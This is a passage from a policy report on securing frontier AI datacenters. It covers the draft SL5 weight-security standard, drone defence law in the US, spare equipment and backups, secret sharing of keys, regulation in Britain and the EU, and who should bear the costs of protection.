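The standard would disrupt training across several sites the most. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and enclaves may not be directly networked, so staff would have to carry any large transfer between them on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work if sites exchanged updates once a day. If accelerators normally exchange updates every ten seconds, a daily exchange would be 8,640 times less frequent. The task force accepts that this could make such training infeasible and has asked for other ideas.

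The effect depends partly on what "facility" means. If a campus of several buildings counts as one facility, a training run that fits on the campus could continue much as before.

Keeping a training run at one site also makes it more vulnerable to sabotage. The draft lists keeping models available as one of its goals, but its detailed rules barely address the loss of a site's power or cooling.

### Whether existing sites can be adapted

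Harris and Harris's sources expected SL5 to require new buildings. The draft claims only that developers can't retrofit these capabilities "on short notice", which could mean that adapting a site is impossible or that it takes years.

Several of the rules favour new construction. Security should influence the choice of site and the layout of the building, and builders should include shielding from the start as far as practicable. Every pipe and cable that enters a Red Zone has to pass through the barrier without weakening it. This is especially difficult for an AI datacenter because it has so many cooling pipes and power cables.

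Other parts of the draft could allow owners to convert existing datacenters. A building can contain both a Red Zone and ordinary space, and the racks can have their own shielding. The task force hasn't decided whether a weight enclave needs a separate building, a separate room or only a separate rack. If a room is enough, an owner might be able to convert one hall and run a protected model there. Converting a site for training a frontier model would be harder, because the training cluster may occupy most of it.

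Outdated chips are a smaller problem for the building, since owners replace accelerators every few years anyway.

Edouard Harris's warning about "stranded assets" goes too far unless most computing moves to protected models. A developer could still use an ordinary site to train less dangerous models and to serve customers, which the draft doesn't allow on the isolated network. A site built mainly to train the most capable model would lose much more of its value.

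### Ready by 2028 or 2029

The expert estimated that meeting SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years. Counted from April 2025, that period would end between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic's August 2026 statement gives no sign that the company was about to meet SL4.

The task force aims for developers to have the option to adopt SL5 in 2028 or 2029. A developer that was ready could then take up to six months to put it into effect, so one that became ready at the end of 2029 might not have the protection until mid-2030.

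Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields including AI. The task force designed SL5 for this situation. If Anthropic's date is right, the most valuable models would exist for one to three years before any developer was ready for SL5.

Anthropic also wrote in May 2026 that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, the central measure, were feasible within one to two years. It postponed the first phase of its prototype from May to September to work on general security improvements, which it expected to do more good.

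By October it was more optimistic. It had built the prototype, begun using some of the necessary controls day to day, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. But it had done little work on the matching physical security, which takes longest if SL5 requires new buildings.

The experts disagree about which defenses would work, as well as about the timetable. Most of the draft would be unnecessary if RAND's most optimistic experts were right about the SL3 measures, and futile if its most pessimistic ones were right about top-priority state operations. Thiergart, whose view falls between these two, thinks the industry started about three years late but can still make attacks much more expensive.

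## Protecting datacenters against sabotage: measures, costs and law

The draft SL5 standard would make weights much harder to steal, but it would do little to keep a site running after an attack. An owner can limit the harm from sabotage fairly cheaply by installing the fix that Harris and Harris describe, storing spare equipment in another building and keeping distant copies of weights and checkpoints. Attacks from the air are harder to deal with, because American law gives the owner of a private site no right to stop a drone and only armed forces can stop a missile.

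### Keeping attackers out

Fences, guards and cameras protect a site against intruders on the ground. The Gladstone fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars and block only the cheapest attacks. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs another $2 billion of cyber and physical defences for AI computing by 2030. That is 0.4 percent of the $500 billion or more already invested in new AI datacenters. But the only source given for this estimate is a property broker's guide to datacenter costs, so it is of little use for budgeting.

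Fences don't stop employees and contractors. According to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI datacenter. Vetting staff to prevent theft also makes sabotage harder.

The October strikes persuaded some Russian operators to protect their outdoor equipment against drones, according to Kommersant sources cited by The Insider. The sources expect customers to pay for this through higher cloud prices, but they gave no figures. Yandex raised most cloud prices by 8 percent in 2025 and some by 5 to 10 percent in May 2026, but these increases don't show the cost of drone protection, because they came before the strikes and Yandex attributed them to more expensive hardware.

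Physical protection of this kind may stop a small drone but not a ballistic missile. Putting a site underground, which UAE officials have considered, would protect more of it, although some equipment has to stay on the surface. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google can't reasonably promise customers in the Gulf that the disruption won't happen again.

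### Who may stop a drone over an American datacenter

An owner who shoots down, jams or takes control of a drone risks breaking several federal criminal laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists laws against destroying aircraft, interfering with communications and hacking. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Defense and Energy already had authority to act against drones. In the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress extended similar powers to state and local police who pass federal training.

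| Who | Detecting a drone | Stopping a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and private guards | Radar, cameras and sound sensors allowed; radio receivers unclear | Not allowed |
| State and local police | Allowed with approved systems after an online course | Allowed after a two-week residential course, with approved systems and a signed plan |
| Justice and Homeland Security | Allowed | Allowed to enforce the law, protect the public or counter a credible threat to certain sites |

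Neither private guards nor contractors who work for a police department can obtain the police certificate. The powers of state and local police expire at the end of 2031, as FCC (2026) notes in an order on the equipment they may use.

Few police officers are trained to stop drones. By 1 July 2026 the only centre that certifies them, an FBI school in Alabama, had trained 61 people from 46 agencies. Keeping one officer on duty around the clock takes at least four people, so all 61 could cover at most 15 sites if they did nothing else. Federal teams can't cover the rest, and ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that the departments themselves consider federal resources insufficient. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the government to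 open more training sites.

Police and their equipment would also usually have to be at the site already, because a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in a minute. The rules help a little, because police can get a standing plan of up to 365 days for a critical infrastructure site instead of writing one for each operation. They still have to judge that a threat is credible and keep their response proportionate.

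Jamming can disrupt the navigation and communications of passing airliners, so caution about it is reasonable. On 9 November 2026, five federal departments agreed on a common process for testing and deploying counter-drone equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The departments haven't published the agreement, so it is unclear whether datacenters will benefit.

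Even the legality of detecting drones is uncertain. Crenshaw and Roberti complain that the July rule's list of equipment that needs no special authority omits radio receivers, which many owners use to find a drone's position and course. Without these receivers, an owner could struggle to get a flight restriction under another federal proposal, which asks applicants to describe drone activity near the site over the previous 24 months.

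That proposal, by the Federal Aviation Administration, would let owners of critical sites apply directly for a ban on most drone flights nearby. They currently need a government sponsor, according to *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable. An applicant would have to show that it already protects the site and that losing the site would cause serious regional or national harm. FAA (2026) estimates a total cost of $21 million to $31 million a year if just over 9,000 sites obtain restrictions. That is roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site a year, including the government's costs.

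A flight restriction would keep law-abiding pilots away, so any drone that still appeared would be more suspicious. It would not stop a saboteur or give the owner any new right to interfere with a drone. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April 2026 would go further by letting trained staff at designated high-risk sites stop drones themselves. It names nuclear plants and important parts of the electricity grid, but a datacenter would qualify only if the homeland security secretary added it.

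### Limiting damage and speeding up repairs

Separate buildings and fire barriers can confine a fire, but firefighters may still have to turn off the power to a whole site, as they did in Strasbourg. If the electrical design allows it, the owner can agree in advance with the fire service on how to cut power to one building and leave the others running. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion piece by a former police officer, recommends joint exercises in which police, firefighters and the operator decide who can authorise emergency access and who coordinates the response. These exercises mainly require staff time.

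A stored spare can save far more time. In the earlier example, it cut the repair from 49 weeks to eight. A $2 billion site loses $7.7 million a week while idle, so saving 41 weeks is worth about $315 million. Assuming a spare costs $5 million, the expected savings exceed its cost if the chance of needing it over the site's life is above 1.6 percent. A large site needs more than one kind of spare.

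Sharing spares would reduce the cost. Suppose ten owners have compatible equipment, each has a 5 percent chance of needing a replacement in a given year, and together they store two spares. Those two would be enough in almost 99 percent of years, and would cost a fifth as much as one spare for each owner. A shared reserve would also take fewer units from a market already short of them.

But this calculation assumes that losses are independent. A state that attacked several sites at once could exhaust the reserve on the first day. Owners would also have to standardise their equipment and agree beforehand on who gets a spare first, which is awkward for competitors.

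A foreign-made spare also carries a legal risk. The August 2026 executive order on grid equipment lets the Department of Energy restrict installation as well as imports, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). Purchases made before the order are generally exempt, but the department can act retroactively in some cases. Before relying on a foreign-made spare, an owner should check whether the order covers it.

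The government could also move damaged sites up the queue for new equipment. The American Security Project supports a bill, H.R. 5927, that would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI projects. That act lets the government require suppliers to fill priority orders first. Putting a damaged site first would delay another customer's order, perhaps one from a hospital or an electricity company.

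### Making one site matter less

Keeping copies at a distant site is the cheapest way to protect a model from the loss of a building. A 10-terabyte training checkpoint takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A developer that sends one every day would lose little more than a day of training progress if the original site burned down.

A developer that lost a datacenter would still need somewhere to continue the work. If a developer needs $30 billion of computing capacity and spreads it over five equal sites, a sixth site of the same size would let it lose any one of them and still have enough capacity. The sixth site costs another $6 billion, three times the American Security Project's estimate for defences across the whole country. It can earn money in normal times, but only from work that the developer is willing to interrupt.

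Renting replacement space after an attack would be difficult, because only about 1 percent of datacenter capacity is available, according to the American Security Project. Competitors can help each other in an emergency. After the first two strikes on its sites, Yandex arranged for three rivals, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, to take customers more quickly. But in a war the rivals can be attacked too, and a drone hit a VK datacenter within ten days.

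A frontier developer could make similar agreements for serving users. It would be harder to find room for a large training run, and the developer may not want its unreleased weights on a competitor's machines.

### Dispersal against secrecy

Every site that runs a model needs its weights, so spreading the work across more sites makes theft easier. Suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any given site. If the chances are independent, a developer with ten sites has an 18 percent chance each year of losing the weights to theft. To bring the total risk back down to that of one site, the developer would have to reduce the risk at each of the ten to about 0.2 percent. In practice the risk at each site might rise instead, because good security staff are scarce and some of the sites may belong to other companies.

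Backups can avoid most of this conflict. An owner can store an encrypted copy of the weights at each of five sites and use a method called secret sharing to divide the key into five pieces, one per site, any three of which can rebuild it. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of destroying each site, the chance of losing at least three, and therefore the model, is 0.9 percent. A thief with a 10 percent chance of breaking into each site has the same 0.9 percent chance of collecting three pieces. With a single ordinary copy, both risks would be 10 percent.

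Secret sharing protects only stored copies. A site running the model needs a usable key, so a thief who takes over that site may not need the other pieces.

Limits on outgoing data also make it harder to send backups. At 13 kilobits per second, the cap that RAND's advice implies for a one-terabyte model, a 10-terabyte checkpoint would take almost 200 years to send. Staff would have to carry encrypted disks to the other site, or the owner would have to build a separate, closely guarded connection. Either option would create a new opportunity for an insider.

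A developer can serve its released models from many sites, since an outage of those models would affect the most people, and train its most sensitive model at one or two well-guarded sites with encrypted backups elsewhere. This protects the sensitive model better than it protects the training schedule, since losing a training site could still stop the run for months. A developer that fears sabotage more than theft might accept extra copies of that model, but one that wants to keep a dangerous model from criminals probably shouldn't.

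### Who is responsible

The owner is responsible for the building, and utilities for the power and water that reach it. Local police answer the first emergency call. The Police1 article raises the concern that developers discuss jobs, tax and electricity with local officials but don't ask the police chief what the department would need in an emergency. Federal agencies become involved in drone defence, major investigations and threats from foreign states.

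The American Security Project argues that no single federal agency coordinates these parts for datacenters. The main American policy, a 2024 memorandum known as NSM-22, divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency. Datacenters don't have their own sector, but a datacenter can belong to the information technology sector or to the sector of the customers it serves. Lee can therefore also be right that the memorandum designated datacenters as a critical part of US infrastructure.

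In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, with the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. According to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), the designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) points out that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. The American Security Project wants a narrower sector that covers only the largest AI datacenters.

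A new sector would give operators a single agency to call, but would not by itself provide more guards, spare equipment or the right to stop drones. Its value would depend on the rules and funding that came with it.

Britain designated datacenters as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation promised operators more government help in preparing for and recovering from emergencies but did not itself create security duties. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to regulate the security of larger datacenters.

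The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 treats datacenter providers as part of a highly critical sector. Providers above a certain size must manage risks to their systems, including physical risks, and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A separate directive on the physical resilience of critical services exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 already covers it.

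The US government's obligations to privately owned American datacenters are least clear abroad, where, according to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines them. The American owner of a datacenter in the Gulf therefore depends mainly on the host country's air defences.

### What recent American law requires

Recent federal legislation places more requirements on government departments than on private AI sites. Besides the new police powers, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to study how to deter cyberattacks on defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them, with a deadline of December 2026. The government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for high-security datacenters for military and intelligence work, but the standards for them did not yet exist in June 2026.

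A 2023 law set security requirements for federal agencies' own datacenters. *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the law was close to expiring in June 2026 with no replacement in sight. Cloud companies that handle sensitive federal work must also maintain backup capacity, but this rule does not cover commercial AI datacenters.

Private operators may soon have to report cyber incidents. A 2022 law will require companies in critical sectors to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* expected the final rules in autumn 2026 and warned that many companies could not tell whether the draft rules covered them. The law concerns cyber incidents, so operators would not necessarily have to report a failed attempt to damage equipment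 by hand.

In mid-November, Congress had still not settled the next defence authorisation act or the Pentagon's funding, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The House version of the act would extend through 2035 a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The law's current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). A separate House spending bill would require scrutiny of proposed datacenters on military bases, Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*.

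### Who should pay

The cheapest protection easily pays for itself, so the main obstacle to installing it may be delay. Opening a $2 billion site a month late costs about $33 million, roughly a hundred times the price of the Gladstone fix, so an owner could reject even a cheap measure if it holds up construction.

More expensive protection may benefit other people more than the owner. Suppose a $3 million measure lowers the chance of a six-month outage from 2 percent to 1 percent over the site's life, and the outage would cost the owner $200 million. The measure saves the owner $2 million on average, so the owner has no financial reason to buy it. If the outage would also cost customers and the government $300 million, the measure saves $5 million on average in total, which is more than its price.

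Operators seem more worried about physical security than before, though this doesn't show that they are spending enough on it. In an industry survey that the American Security Project cites, 61 percent of respondents called physical security a leading threat to American datacenters, up from 40 percent in 2024.

A mandate would solve part of the problem by making competitors bear the same cost. The American Security Project wants federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security, while Lee would rather give operators incentives to meet standards. A mandate suits simple measures that an inspector can check, such as a spare in a separate building or a tested backup. It works less well against a state, which can study the minimum standard and plan an attack that exceeds it. Requiring drone defence would make no sense while owners have no right to stop drones.

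Insurers could encourage the same simple measures by charging less for sites with spares and separate buildings. But policies usually exclude acts of war, so after a covert attack the owner and insurer might spend years arguing over whether a government was behind it. Insurers also have no record of successful peacetime sabotage at frontier sites on which to base their prices. Even if the insurer paid, the owner would still have to wait just as long for a replacement transformer.

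Public money is most justified for protection that only governments can provide, such as air defence, intelligence and trained police. The case for spending it on basic precautions is weak, since a company that can build a $32 billion campus can afford the Gladstone fix. There is a moderate case for using it to help fund a shared reserve of large spares, which would also protect the public from long outages, though owners could reasonably pay most of the cost.

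Proposed federal spending might help indirectly. The Senate's defence spending bill includes $2 billion for a military counter-drone task force, and the administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* (2026). The government would pay directly for protection at its own sites and could build it in from the start. But the $46 billion depended on a separate budget package that Congress had not passed, and House appropriators called that way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated".
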